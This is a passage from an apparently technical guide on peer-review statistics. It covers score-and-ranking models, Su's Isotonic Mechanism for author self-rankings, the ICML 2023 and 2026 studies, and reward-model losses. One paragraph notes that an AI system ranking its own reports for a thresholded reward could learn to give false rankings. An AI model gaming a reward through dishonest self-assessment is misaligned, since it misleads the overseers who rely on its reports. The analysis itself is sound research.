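The average scores left four pairs of proposals tied. Adding the reviewers' rankings broke two of the ties, for 7th and 11th place. A tie for second place remained because the reviewers were evenly split between the two proposals, and another remained because nobody had ranked either proposal in the pair. One proposal fell from 9th place to 12th. The top three stayed the same, so a funder with money for three proposals would have made the same choice.

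Adding the rankings made first place less certain, which would matter to a funder that could afford only one project. From the scores alone, Gallo and colleagues estimated a 99.7% probability that the leading proposal belonged in first place. With the rankings, this fell to 57.6%, because several reviewers had put one of the other two leaders first.

AIBS showed its reviewers the panel's averages just before they ranked the proposals. A laboratory shouldn't copy this, because some reviewers may have followed the averages instead of their own judgment. Ranking only a top six also suits a funder better than a laboratory that wants training rewards, because only 11 of the 28 proposals appeared on anyone's list. A reviewer with four or five reports can rank them all.

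### One model for scores and rankings

Gallo and colleagues combined the two kinds of judgment with the Mallows–Binomial model, from Pearce and Erosheva (2022), in *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores*. Its inputs are whole-number scores from 0 (best) to *M* (worst) and each reviewer's ranking, which may cover only the top few reports. It gives the probability of one reviewer's ranking π and scores $x_1, x_2, \dots$ as

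$$P(\pi, x) = \frac{e^{-\theta\, d(\pi,\,\pi_0)}}{\psi(\theta)} \times \prod_j \frac{M!}{x_j!\,(M-x_j)!}\,(1-p_j)^{M-x_j}\, p_j^{x_j}$$

Here $p_j$ is the quality of report *j*, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and its expected score is $M p_j$. The order of the reports by quality is $\pi_0$, and *d* counts the pairs that the reviewer ranked in the opposite order. A large θ means that rankings rarely depart from $\pi_0$, and ψ makes the probabilities add up to one. The analyst chooses the values of $p_j$ and θ that make all the reviewers' scores and rankings most probable. This gives an estimated quality for each report and an overall order. Repeating the calculation on resampled data gives a margin of error for both.

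Gallo and colleagues constructed an example in which 16 reviewers score three proposals, here called P, Q and R, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Number of reviewers | Scores for P, Q and R | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0, 1, 3 | P, Q, R |
| 7 | 1, 0, 3 | P, Q, R |
| 2 | 3, 0, 3 | Q, P, R |

Q has the better average score, 0.44 against 0.81 for P (lower is better), but 14 of the 16 reviewers ranked P first. Two reviewers gave P a 3, which raised its average a lot, but they account for only two of the 16 rankings. The qualities that best fit the scores are 0.11 for Q and 0.20 for P. If P has to be at least as good as Q, the best fit is 0.16 for both, and the scores are about a third as probable. But the rankings are more than 40 million times as probable with P first. The model therefore puts P first but gives P and Q almost the same quality.

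That huge ratio depends on the model's assumption that reviewers err independently, which is doubtful after a discussion. The model also assumes that a reviewer's ranking and scores are separate measurements of the same quality, and that all reviewers have the same standards, so it doesn't correct for leniency. It treats a score like the number of heads in *M* coin tosses, so a score on a 0 to 40 scale counts ten times as much as one on a 0 to 4 scale, even if reviewers can't use the extra levels.

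The Mallows–Binomial model suits a panel whose members all consider the same proposals, apart from a few conflicts of interest. It wouldn't suit the six reports, because each reviewer read only four. *Modeling Preferences* (Pearce and Erosheva, 2023) replaces the ranking half with a form of the Bradley–Terry model, so that reviewers can read different reports. The new model can also identify groups of reviewers with different preferences. On a 2021 AIBS panel, it put 16 reviewers in one group and the remaining reviewer in another, and the funder could then look into that reviewer's preferences.

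Pearce and Erosheva also simulated a conference with 50 papers, in which each reviewer ranked their four favorites. In every setting they tried, combining scores and rankings put more pairs of papers in the right order than averaging the scores did. The gain was largest when papers had few reviews or the scale had only five levels. These results are a best case, because the simulated reviewers behaved exactly as the model assumes.

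### Adjusting each review's score

Area chairs often want to see what each reviewer thought, which an overall quality estimate doesn't show. Liu and colleagues' method instead produces an adjusted score for every review. It takes whole-number scores and rankings, which may leave some pairs unranked. It assumes that a score of 7 stands for an opinion between 6.5 and 7.5, and that reviewers never rank a report above one they scored higher.

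If $s_{ij}$ is reviewer *j*'s score for report *i*, the adjusted scores $y_{ij}$ minimize

$$\sum_{i,j} (y_{ij} - \bar y_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} (y_{ij} - s_{ij})^2$$

where $\bar y_i$ is the report's average adjusted score. No score may move by more than half a point, and a report that a reviewer ranked higher must end up at least 0.05 points above the other. The first sum pulls the reviewers of a report toward each other, and the second keeps each score near the original. To choose λ, the analyst rounds the scores even more coarsely and picks the value that best recovers the originals.

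Suppose Reviewer 1 gives reports S and T a 7 each but ranks T higher. Reviewer 2 gives S an 8 and T a 6. The table uses a λ of 1.

| | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1's score | 7 | 7 |
| Adjusted without the ranking | 7.25 | 6.75 |
| Adjusted with the ranking | 6.98 | 7.03 |
| Mean of both reviewers' original scores | 7.50 | 6.50 |
| Mean of both adjusted scores, with the ranking | 7.32 | 6.68 |

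Without the ranking, the method would wrongly estimate from Reviewer 2's scores that Reviewer 1 slightly preferred S. Adding the ranking corrects this estimate and brings the means closer together, but it doesn't show how much Reviewer 1 preferred T. The gap of 0.05 is the minimum the analyst chose.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 426 papers from ICLR 2017. They took the original ten-level scores as the reviewers' true opinions, merged them into five levels and tried to recover the original order. Their method made about 30% fewer ordering errors than the best alternative. But ICLR hadn't collected rankings that year, so they derived the rankings from the original scores, which meant the rankings contained no errors. The test shows that rankings can restore the detail a coarse scale loses if reviewers rank as precisely as they would score on a finer scale, but it doesn't measure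 whether the result is closer to the papers' real quality.

### Using the order already in the scores

*From Authors to Reviewers* (Wang and Shi, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't require asking reviewers an extra question. The method assumes that reviewers compare the papers they have read and adjust their scores to match, so the order of a reviewer's scores is informative even if the reviewer is lenient or harsh.

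Their method combines these orders into a single ranking. Papers that never lose to another form the top tier. The analyst removes them and repeats the process with the remaining papers to find each lower tier. Average scores decide the order within a tier. The analyst then changes the papers' average scores as little as possible to fit the overall ranking, and takes the midpoint between the adjusted and original averages.

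For the six reports, this gives the order A, E, C, B, D, F, which is correct except that C and E should be tied. A and E have average scores of 6 and 7, which contradicts this order, so both scores become 6.5. The midpoints between these and the original averages are 6.25 for A and 6.75 for E, so E is still ahead. The method only halves the error, whereas least squares recovered the right qualities because it also uses the distances between a reviewer's scores.

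Wang and Shi tested their method on 6,538 simulated papers modeled on the submissions to ICML 2023. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in a paper's estimated quality.

| Simulated reviewers | Average scores | With reviewers' rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency up to 2 points either way, with noise | 0.850 | 0.752 |
| Leniency up to 3 points either way, with noise | 1.077 | 0.888 |
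| Leniency up to 2 points either way, no noise | 0.693 | 0.598 |
| No leniency, with noise | 0.589 | 0.614 |

The method helps when reviewers differ a lot in leniency and makes results slightly worse when they don't. In the first row, leniency probably causes more of the error than noise does, since it produces a larger error on its own. At NeurIPS 2014, the variance of leniency was only about a fifth of the variance of noise, so a real conference may gain much less. Wang and Shi call their method a heuristic without theoretical support, and they didn't compare it with an ordinary correction for leniency. A laboratory that can estimate its reviewers' leniency should try the ordinary correction first.

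### When a ranking contradicts the scores

Reviewers' rankings often contradict their scores. On another AIBS panel from 2020, seven reviewers ranked their top proposals out of 18, and each contradicted their own scores on between 2 and 22 pairs of proposals. These contradictions made up about 9% of all the comparisons their rankings imply. On the 2021 panel, only one of the 17 reviewers was fully consistent.

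Some contradictions at NeurIPS 2016 were hard to explain as small changes of mind. In 55 cases, a reviewer had scored one paper higher than another on all four criteria but ranked it lower. In 349 cases, a reviewer had reported a fatal flaw in one paper but ranked it above a paper without one. Shah and colleagues suggest that either these reviewers were careless or the criteria left out something that mattered to them.

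Reviewers may also have good reasons for rankings that contradict their scores. AIBS reviewers scored proposals one at a time but ranked them after hearing about all of them. They also scored on a scale that described strengths and weaknesses, but ranked proposals according to what they wanted to fund. Gallo and colleagues suspect that scoring leads reviewers to mark down important projects for a series of minor faults. A laboratory that plans to combine scores and rankings should ask for both on the same basis, such as overall research quality.

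When a reviewer's ranking conflicts with their scores, the best remedy is to ask the reviewer. The form can compare the two as soon as the reviewer enters the ranking and show any pair where they conflict. The reviewer can then correct either answer, or keep both and explain why. The laboratory should also save the original answers, because frequent corrections may mean that the scale or the rubric is unclear.

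If a reviewer's ranking contradicts their scores and they don't reply when asked about it, whether to use the ranking or the scores depends on the purpose. The ranking is better evidence for choosing among the reports in a batch, since the reviewer had seen them all by then. The score is the only evidence of whether a report meets a fixed standard. Liu and colleagues' method can't process a contradictory ranking. The Mallows–Binomial model treats the conflict as random error, which is reasonable when the scores are one level apart but not when the conflict involves a fatal flaw.

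### When to skip the ranking

In their proposal for ranking summaries, Arbuzov and colleagues assume that a full review takes two hours and that reading and ranking a summary takes six minutes. If ranking a report also takes six minutes, a reviewer with five reports would spend half an hour ranking them, on top of the ten hours spent reviewing them. The laboratory could instead use that time to collect 5% more reviews.

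The table compares the two by the correlation of the mean score with quality, using Visscher and Yengo's calculations for four reviews per report, each with a reliability of one third. The last column assumes that rankings recover all the information the scale loses, but a ranking of five reports can't recover that much.

| Levels on the form | Scores only | 5% more reviews | Scores and perfect rankings |
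|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.816 |
| 10 | 0.811 | 0.818 | 0.816 |

On a five-level form, ranking is a better use of time than more reviews if it recovers at least about 40% of the loss. On a ten-level form, more reviews are better than even perfect rankings. Ranking is also a poor use of time if a reviewer read the reports weeks apart and would have to reread them, or if the reports are too different to compare.

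Another option is to have reviewers compare only the reports they scored equally. After a reviewer has scored a batch, the form can list the tied reports and let the reviewer choose the better one or "no difference". This breaks ties in less time than a full ranking takes, but it won't reveal cases where a reviewer prefers a report to one they scored higher.

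## Asking authors to rank their own submissions

Authors know their own papers without any extra reading, and at large conferences many of them submit several. Of the 18,535 authors at ICML 2023, 4,505 had at least two papers under review, and 77% of the papers had at least one such author. To use this knowledge, the statistician Weijie Su proposed the Isotonic Mechanism in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021). Authors rank their own papers, and the conference then changes the review scores as little as possible to fit that order.

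Su asks authors to rank their papers because authors want high scores and could rate all their papers as excellent. A ranking requires them to place some papers below others. The method still depends on whether authors know which of their papers are better and are willing to say so.

### Fitting the scores to the author's order

The author gives the order before seeing any reviews. If paper $\pi(1)$ is the author's best, $\pi(2)$ the next best and so on, and the papers then get average scores $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the adjusted scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the solution to

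$$\min_r \sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - r_i)^2 \quad \text{with} \quad r_{\pi(1)} \ge r_{\pi(2)} \ge \dots \ge r_{\pi(n)}$$

In ICML's example of the method, Papers 1 to 4 have scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, and their author ranks Paper 1 first, then Paper 3, Paper 2 and Paper 4. In the author's order, the scores are 8, 4, 7 and 3. Paper 3 is ranked above Paper 2 but has a lower score, so the method replaces both scores with their average, 5.5. The adjusted scores of Papers 1 to 4 are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. If the average had been higher than the score before it or lower than the score after it, the method would have included that score in the average too, and repeated this until no score was higher than the one before it.

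The author ranked Paper 3 above Paper 2, but the two end up tied. A tie is the smallest change that removes the contradiction, and the ranking doesn't show how much better the author thinks Paper 3 is.

*A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism* (Su, 2022) proves that if the author's order is right, the adjusted scores never have a larger total squared error than the raw ones. Suppose the true qualities of the four papers are 7, 5, 6 and 4. The squared errors then add up to 10 for the raw scores (1 + 4 + 4 + 1) and 2.5 for the adjusted scores.

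The improvement is largest when the scores are noisy and the author has many papers of similar quality. For a fixed gap in quality between the author's best and worst papers, the total squared error of the raw scores grows in proportion to the number of papers, while the error of the adjusted scores grows at most in proportion to the cube root of that number. If the papers differ so much in quality that the reviewers' scores already put them in the right order, the author's ranking doesn't change the scores.

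The adjustment also leaves the author's average score unchanged. An author whose papers all went to harsh reviewers still has low scores afterwards, so the method does not replace a correction for reviewer leniency. It has no effect on the score of an author with only one paper.

### Why an honest ranking can pay

Su proves that authors do best on average by giving the true order, under three assumptions:

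- The author knows the true order.
- The errors in the scores are exchangeable, which means that swapping errors between the author's papers gives an equally likely outcome. Reviewers may all be harsh, as long as they are no more likely to be harsh on one of the author's papers than on another.
- The author wants the highest expected value of $U(r_1) + \dots + U(r_n)$, where *U* never decreases and is convex. Convexity means that each additional point is worth at least as much to the author as the one before.

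Su defends convexity by pointing to conference rewards. A talk brings a paper slightly more attention than a poster, but a best-paper award brings far more than either.

The result is easiest to understand when the review scores have no errors. If an author has papers of quality 8 and 5 and ranks them honestly, the scores stay at 8 and 5. If the author reverses the order, both scores become 6.5. The scores add up to 13 either way, but because *U* is convex, the sum of *U* over the two papers is higher when the scores are further apart. With $U(x) = x^2$, the honest ranking gives 89 and the reversed ranking gives 84.5.

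Errors in the scores complicate this, because an honest ranking can also contradict them. Suppose Paper A has a true quality of 7 and Paper B has a true quality of 5. One paper's score has an error of +1 and the other's has an error of −2. Because the errors are exchangeable, each paper is equally likely to get either one.

| Errors for A and B | Raw scores | Adjusted, honest order | Adjusted, reversed order |
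|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −2 | 8 and 3 | 8 and 3 | 5.5 and 5.5 |
| −2 and +1 | 5 and 6 | 5.5 and 5.5 | 5 and 6 |

The scores add up to 11 in every case. They are five points apart or tied if the author ranks honestly, and tied or one point apart if the author reverses the order. With $U(x) = x^2$, the author's expected utility is 66.75 for the honest ranking and 60.75 for the reversed one.

The general proof makes the same comparison for any number of papers. It pairs each honest outcome with an equally likely dishonest one in which each position on the author's list has the same error. The first *k* papers on an honest list are the *k* best, so for every *k* their scores add up to at least as much as the first *k* scores on the dishonest list. Su shows that this remains true after the adjustment. The honest scores are therefore at least as spread out as the dishonest ones, with the same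 total, and an inequality of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya implies that their sum under any convex *U* is at least as high.

An author who doesn't know the full order can divide the papers into groups, such as the best three and the rest, and still does best by grouping them truthfully. An author choosing between two imperfect rankings does at least as well with one that corrects some of the other's mistakes.

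### Which questions authors will answer honestly

A conference would learn more from authors' own scores than from a ranking, but Su proves that authors can't be relied on to report those scores honestly. In the model, the author picks one of several possible answers, and the conference moves the review scores to the nearest values that fit it. Authors will be honest for every convex *U* only if every boundary between two answers lies where two papers are equally good, so the conference can ask only questions that authors could answer by comparing papers in pairs.

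Three questions show why, again without errors in the scores.

| Question | True quality | Scores after an honest answer | Scores after a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paper A worth at least 6 points? | A 5.8 | 5.8 | 6 |
| Is A at least 2 points better than B? | A 7, B 5.2 | 7 and 5.2 | 7.1 and 5.1 |
| Is A better than B? | A 6.1, B 5.9 | 6.1 and 5.9 | 6 and 6 |

In the first row, a false answer raises the score, so the author gains. In the second, it spreads the scores, so the author loses nothing and may gain. In the last row, it pulls the scores together, and it would do the same if B were slightly better than A. At any boundary where no two papers are tied, moving away in one direction has roughly the opposite effect from moving away in the other, so some author on one side would gain by claiming to be on the other.

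Some questions about order can also reward dishonest answers. If the conference proposes one complete order and asks only whether it is exactly right, an author whose papers are almost equally good may do better to say no even when the order is correct, because that answer restricts the scores less. A full ranking is the most detailed information a conference can ask for and still get honest answers for every convex *U*. A conference that knew an author's *U* could sometimes ask for more. For example, Su shows that if *U* is the square of the score, authors would honestly report the ratios between their papers' qualities. But a conference has no way of knowing each author's *U*.

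### A cutoff can reward a false ranking

The guarantee fails when an author cares about scores only because they determine acceptance. Suppose a conference accepts every paper with an adjusted score of at least 6, and an author with papers scored 8 and 5 wants as many acceptances as possible. An honest ranking leaves the scores unchanged, and the conference accepts only the first paper. If the author ranks the weaker paper first, the adjustment averages the scores to 6.5 each, and the conference accepts both.

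This utility isn't convex, because it jumps at 6 and is flat above it. Su proves that for any utility that isn't convex, there are true qualities and errors for which a false ranking benefits the author. But with scores of 6.5 and 4, the false ranking would change both scores to 5.25, and the author would lose the one acceptance. An author who wants to exploit the cutoff therefore has to roughly predict the reviewers' scores.

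Real conferences don't use a strict score cutoff, but their decisions are close enough to one to create the same temptation. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2026) plots the share of papers accepted at ICLR 2021 and 2022 against their average scores. The share rose steeply between about 4.5 and 6.5 and was almost flat above 7. An author with one safe paper and one borderline paper therefore has a reason to falsely rank the borderline one higher.

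A related problem would arise if a laboratory asked its AI system to rank reports the system had written. The adjustment preserves the total score of a batch, so if the reward were the adjusted score, the total reward would be the same whatever order the system gave. Training on that total would not favor honest rankings over false ones. If the laboratory rewarded only reports above a threshold, training could favor false rankings. The evidence in the rest of this section comes from human authors and may not carry over to a system that judges its own work.

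### How well authors know their own papers

Authors who rank their papers honestly can still misjudge them. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, shortly after the deadline. They asked each author to estimate each paper's chance of acceptance, and asked those with several papers to rank them by scientific contribution. They promised that the answers would not affect decisions and that reviewers and co-authors would not see them.

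Authors' median prediction was a 70% chance of acceptance, although the question included NeurIPS's recent acceptance rate of about 21%. The actual rate in 2021 was 25.8%. Predictions up to about 35% matched the real acceptance rates well, but above that level, papers with higher predictions were not more likely to be accepted. In more than one response in twenty, the author predicted a 100% chance. Authors gave only about a quarter of the possible responses, and some may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked.

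Overconfidence does little harm to a ranking, since an author who overrates all their papers equally still puts them in the right order. Disagreement about the order is more serious. Co-authors who ranked the same two papers without a tie disagreed about the order 32% of the time. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time.

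Rastogi and colleagues conclude that the Isotonic Mechanism can't treat an author's ranking as a gold standard. They also question whether papers have a single true quality, since authors should know it if anyone does, yet co-authors disagree. The survey doesn't show whether co-authors disagree because they misjudge the same quality or because they value different things. Either way, two conflicting rankings can't both be the true order that Su's theorem assumes the author knows.

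The authors also distinguished quality from the chance of acceptance. In 7% of the comparisons where an author had ranked two papers and given them different chances, the author gave the lower chance to the paper they ranked higher. Asking authors to predict the reviewers' opinion will therefore sometimes produce a different order than asking them to rank by quality.

### The ICML 2023 experiment

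Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, tested the method on real rankings. Right after the submission deadline, they asked all ICML authors with several papers to rank their own papers, and said the conference would not use the answers. They received 1,342 rankings, covering 2,592 of the 6,538 submissions.

Nobody knows a paper's true quality, so they used other reviews of the same paper as a substitute. For each of 2,530 papers with at least two reviews, they picked one score at random as the raw score and averaged the rest. They then adjusted the raw scores to fit the authors' rankings and measured whether this brought them closer to the held-out averages. Those averages contain errors too, but these add the same amount, on average, to the squared error of the raw and the adjusted scores. The difference between the two squared errors is therefore a fair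 estimate of the real improvement, if "true quality" means the average score that a very large number of reviewers would give.

Most papers have several authors, who may submit different rankings, and Su and colleagues tried three ways of handling this.

| Method | How it works | Mean squared error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | No adjustment | 2.57 | – |
| Simple averaging | Adjust the scores separately for each author's ranking, then average the results for each paper | 1.97 | 23% |
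| Greedy | Apply the longest ranking, set its papers aside, and repeat with the remaining authors and papers | 2.02 | 21% |
| Multi-owner | Divide the papers into blocks that share the same authors, then average the adjusted scores within each block | 2.07 | 19% |

Simple averaging reduced the error most, but it doesn't generally guarantee that authors do best by being honest. The other two methods guarantee this under certain conditions.

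The improvement grew with the number of papers an author ranked. For authors who ranked two, the error fell 15%, from 2.55 to 2.17. For those who ranked 17, the largest number, it fell from 2.16 to 1.00, but there were only two such authors.

Part of the improvement would have occurred even if authors had ranked their papers at random. A single review is so noisy that averaging two papers' scores often brings both closer to the truth, whichever paper is better. To estimate roughly how large this effect could be, suppose an author's two papers differ in quality as much as two papers picked at random from the conference, one review has a reliability of one third, and quality and errors follow bell curves. In the middle row of the table, the author's judgments contain enough error that two co-authors with independent errors of that size would disagree about which paper is better in 32% of pairs,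 as co-authors did at NeurIPS 2021.

| Author's ranking of two papers | Change in squared error, one review per paper | Change in squared error, mean of four reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | −19% | −13% |
| As unreliable as the co-authors' disagreement implies | −18% | −8% |
| Coin toss | −13% | +25% |

With one review per paper, a random ranking gives two thirds of the improvement that a perfect ranking would, so the comparison at ICML can't show how much the authors knew. With the mean of four reviews, which is closer to what a conference uses, random rankings make the scores worse. Realistic rankings still help, but less than the single-review results suggest. Su and colleagues also found an improvement when they started from two reviews per paper instead of one.

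Other results from the experiment show that the rankings did contain information. Before authors replied to the reviews, their top-ranked papers averaged 4.80 and their bottom-ranked papers 4.50. ICML accepted 38% of the top-ranked papers and 26% of the bottom-ranked ones. But in 42% of cases, an author's bottom-ranked paper scored at least as high as their top-ranked one.

The adjustment made almost no difference in choosing the very best papers. ICML selected 81 of the ranked papers for talks. Of these, 32 were among the 81 papers with the highest adjusted scores, and 31 were among the 81 with the highest raw scores. This comparison somewhat favors the raw scores, because the people who chose the talks had seen those scores. When Su and colleagues reversed the rankings of a random fifth of the authors, the number of selected papers in the adjusted top 81 fell from 32 to 26.

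### Citations to the authors' favorites

Review scores are a weak standard for judging authors' rankings, because authors may know things about a paper that reviewers miss. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) therefore counted the citations that the ICML 2023 papers received over the 16 months from the start of the conference. The count covers 1,527 of the ranked papers, from 797 authors. The table compares each author's top and bottom papers, first by the author's own ranking and then by the final review scores.

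| Average citations | Accepted papers, top | Accepted papers, bottom | Rejected papers, top | Rejected papers, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| By review scores | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Papers that authors ranked first got about twice as many citations on average as those they ranked last. The differences by review score were smaller, and chance could explain them. A small number of very successful papers account for most of the doubling. The median accepted paper had 8 citations if ranked first and 6 if ranked last, and for rejected papers the medians were 3 and 2.

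Twenty-two papers had more than 150 citations. Of these, 17 were ranked first by at least one author and 5 were ranked last by at least one author. One paper was in both groups because its authors disagreed. The most cited paper, with 979 citations, was its authors' first choice, although reviewers had scored it below the authors' other submissions. ICML had rejected 7 of the 22, including 4 that at least one author had ranked first.

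Some of the 17 could be due to chance, because an author with two papers has to rank one of them first, and a paper with several authors has several chances to be ranked first. Review scores also did fairly well. Of the same 22 papers, 14 had the highest first-round score among an author's submissions, three fewer than authors ranked first.

Authors may also have helped their predictions come true, since they are likely to give more talks about a favorite paper, publicize it more and put more work into its code. Su and colleagues checked several such explanations. Authors had posted their top and bottom papers online only four days apart on average, and excluding self-citations did not remove the citation gap. Top-ranked papers also had more than twice as many citations as bottom-ranked ones in the first two months after the conference opened. Publicity at the conference could hardly have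 caused those early citations, because new papers take months to write.

Authors could have promoted their papers before the conference, because the papers had gone online in early March on average, more than four months before it opened in late July. Other researchers also had time to cite them before then. The check on the first two months can't rule out that promotion at the conference or afterwards added to the later citations, which are most of the total. Promotion could therefore explain part of the gap, but we can't tell from these data how much. Su and colleagues also found that code for top-ranked papers received more than twice as many stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but promotion affects stars as well.

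Even without promotion, the study would show only that authors can predict attention, not that they know which of their experiments would hold up.

### ICML 2026's use of rankings

ICML brought authors' rankings into its review process in 2026, when it received 26,600 submissions. Weijie Su was the conference's Integrity Chair. Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, describe the procedure:

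1. After the deadline, authors with several papers may rank them by quality and significance. They can also decline.
2. When the first-round scores are in, ICML adjusts them to fit each author's ranking and averages the results for papers with several authors.
3. ICML calculates how far each paper's adjusted score is from its original one, ignoring the direction, and sorts the papers into a few categories by the size of the difference.
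4. Area chairs see the category. They can recruit another reviewer, reread the reviews or do nothing.

No paper is accepted or rejected automatically because of a ranking. In ICML's four-paper example, Papers 2 and 3 would both have a difference of 1.5, and their area chairs wouldn't learn that the author thought one score too high and the other too low. Hiding the direction is meant to keep chairs from simply adopting the author's opinion. But they can sometimes guess the direction, because the adjustment never raises the highest score among an author's papers and never lowers the lowest.

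The policy also gives authors some reason to be careful. An author whose ranking contradicts the reviewers' scores draws attention to the higher-scored paper as well as the lower-scored one. Authors who declare all their papers equally good leave every score unchanged and trigger no flags.

The proof that honest rankings are in authors' interest, which Su and Su cite, doesn't cover this policy. It applies to authors who benefit directly from adjusted scores, whereas authors under this policy get only a chance of extra scrutiny. ICML also chose simple averaging because it had reduced the error most, but that method doesn't generally guarantee honest rankings. The main argument for the policy is that it can do little harm.

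There is some evidence that the flags find questionable reviews. In the 2023 data, papers with large differences between raw and adjusted scores tended to have less confident reviewers and more disagreement among them. In a later survey, Su and colleagues asked authors which paper's reviews had surprised them most. The largest score difference identified that paper in 79% of cases, compared with 50% for the largest disagreement among reviewers and 42% for the lowest reviewer confidence. But the score difference is calculated from the author's own ranking, so it should match the author's surprise even if the reviewers were right.

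The 2023 authors knew that their rankings had no consequences, and only 59% said they would probably give the same ranking if it counted. In May 2026, Su and colleagues wrote that a randomized experiment was under way at ICML 2026 to measure how the length of an author's ranking affects the results, with findings expected later that year. To learn whether authors rank differently when their rankings count, a conference would have to use only some authors' rankings and tell each author whether theirs would be used.

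### Prolific authors, favored students and repeated play

The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published the ICML 2023 study with comments from other researchers, which Su and colleagues summarized and answered in a rejoinder.

Ying Wang and Mengye Ren, and separately Sanmi Koyejo and Andreas Haupt, objected that the method helps prolific authors most. A long ranking contains more information than a short one, so the scores of a senior researcher with many papers become more accurate than those of a student with two. Su and colleagues replied that a more accurate score isn't necessarily a higher one, and that ICML uses the score only to direct area chairs' attention. Averaging over co-authors also reduces the influence of any one long ranking.

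They also tested a remedy, dividing a long list into blocks by topic and adjusting each block separately. The squared error rose from 1.00 to 1.35 for the two authors with 17 papers and fell from 2.17 to 2.10 for authors with two. The overall reduction in error was still about 21%, so the conference could make the gains more equal with little loss of accuracy. But blocks don't help papers whose authors have no other submissions, and 23% of papers in 2023 were in this group.

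Several commentators worried that authors would favor particular papers. A professor might put a graduating student's paper first to help the student find a job, or researchers might favor their first-author papers. Su's theory allows for authors who value a high score more on their better papers, but not for authors who value it more on a weaker one. Su and colleagues accept this objection. They add that a professor who ranks many papers from one laboratory could turn part of the conference's review into the laboratory's own decision about whose work to promote.

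Weichen Wang and Chengchun Shi pointed out that conferences take place every year, so authors can learn to exploit the method even if they don't see how at first. Wang and Ren suggested that authors might use AI to write extra papers just to change their rankings. Authors have a reason to do this, because adding a filler paper at the bottom of a ranking can never lower the adjusted scores of the papers above it, and it raises some of them if the filler's score is higher than the adjusted score of the paper just above it. For example, if a real paper gets a 5 and the filler below it gets a 6, both are adjusted to 5.5.

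Su and colleagues answer that conferences should begin with low-stakes uses, introduce them gradually or at random, and watch how authors respond. They concede that even though the theorem is correct, the method could fail in practice if authors don't understand why honesty is in their interest, or if they want something the theorem doesn't account for. They have data to support their replies on accuracy, but only a plan to collect data on gaming. Until those data exist, the objections about incentives are a good reason not to let adjusted scores decide acceptances.

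### Nominating a paper for an award

Best-paper awards avoid some of these problems. Wen and colleagues propose that each author nominate one accepted paper and that the award committee consider its adjusted score. If the author cares only about how high that score is, honesty is the best strategy for any utility that never decreases as the score rises, even one with a sharp cutoff. For example, if two papers have quality 8 and 5 and reviewers score them without error, nominating the better one gives an adjusted score of 8, while nominating the other gives 6.5. Only the nominated paper counts, so the author has no reason to shift points to another. Nominating a paper also can't hurt it, because the adjustment never lowers the score of the paper ranked first.

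If authors may nominate several papers, the guarantee again requires convexity, which is more plausible for awards than for acceptance. Wen and colleagues examined awards at ICLR from 2019 to 2023 and NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023, and found that a paper's chance of winning rose increasingly fast with its score. Even the highest scores did not make an award nearly certain, so the chance of winning didn't level off at the top the way the chance of acceptance does.

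Authors had ranked three of the six papers that won awards at ICML 2023, and each of the three had an author who ranked it first. That fits the proposal, but three papers is a very small sample. In their study of the 2023 rankings, Su and colleagues suggest a more cautious version, in which the committee chooses winners without seeing any rankings and the conference's chairs then ask for more evidence if a winner's authors had ranked it low.

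A professor can still favor a student by nominating the student's paper over a better one, and an award would help that student more than an ordinary acceptance. Co-authors may also nominate different papers. But because the conference has already decided which papers to accept, a bad nomination can affect only the award.

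## Turning expert judgments into a training reward

An award committee considers a few dozen papers, but a laboratory training an AI system needs a reward for every report the system writes. Experts can't read them all, so a reward model has to extend their judgments to the rest. The format of the judgments affects what the reward model can learn, and the system's improvement then depends on how the training method uses the rewards.

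### From judgments to rewards

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. The laboratory replaces the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, $r(x)$, for a report $x$. The laboratory also chooses a loss, a formula that measures how badly these numbers fit the experts' judgments. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

For absolute scores, the simplest loss is the squared error. If an expert gave the report a score of *s*, the loss is

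$$(r(x) - s)^2$$

This is regression, and it puts the rewards on the experts' own scale, but it also reproduces differences in the experts' leniency. The squared error is smallest when the model predicts each report's mean score, so in the example of the six reports the model would learn to put E above A, although A is better. The laboratory should correct the scores for leniency before using them this way.

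For pairwise comparisons, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry loss,

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x_w) - r(x_l))}}$$

where $x_w$ is the report the expert preferred and $x_l$ is the other one. This is the Bradley–Terry model from before, except that a function of the text replaces the separate estimate for each report, so the model can also score reports that nobody has compared. If both reports get the same number, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred report is two points ahead and rises to 2.13 when it is two points behind, so training works hardest on pairs that the model has in the wrong order. Leniency cancels out if the same expert judged both reports. Reviewer 3 read both A and E and scored A higher, so a pair made from those two scores teaches the right order.

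A listwise loss handles a whole set at once. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, trained reward models on researchers' ratings of five ideas for the same research request, on a scale from −2 to 2. They converted the ratings $y_i$ into shares that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/0.5}}{\sum_k e^{y_k/0.5}}$$

Ratings of 2, 1, 1, 0 and −1 become shares of about 77%, 10.5%, 10.5%, 1.4% and 0.2%. The model's five outputs go through the same formula, and the loss is smallest when the two sets of shares match. Because the highest-rated idea gets most of the total, the model mainly learns to find it. If the experts gave a ranking without ratings, the laboratory can instead use the probability of that ranking under the Plackett–Luce model.

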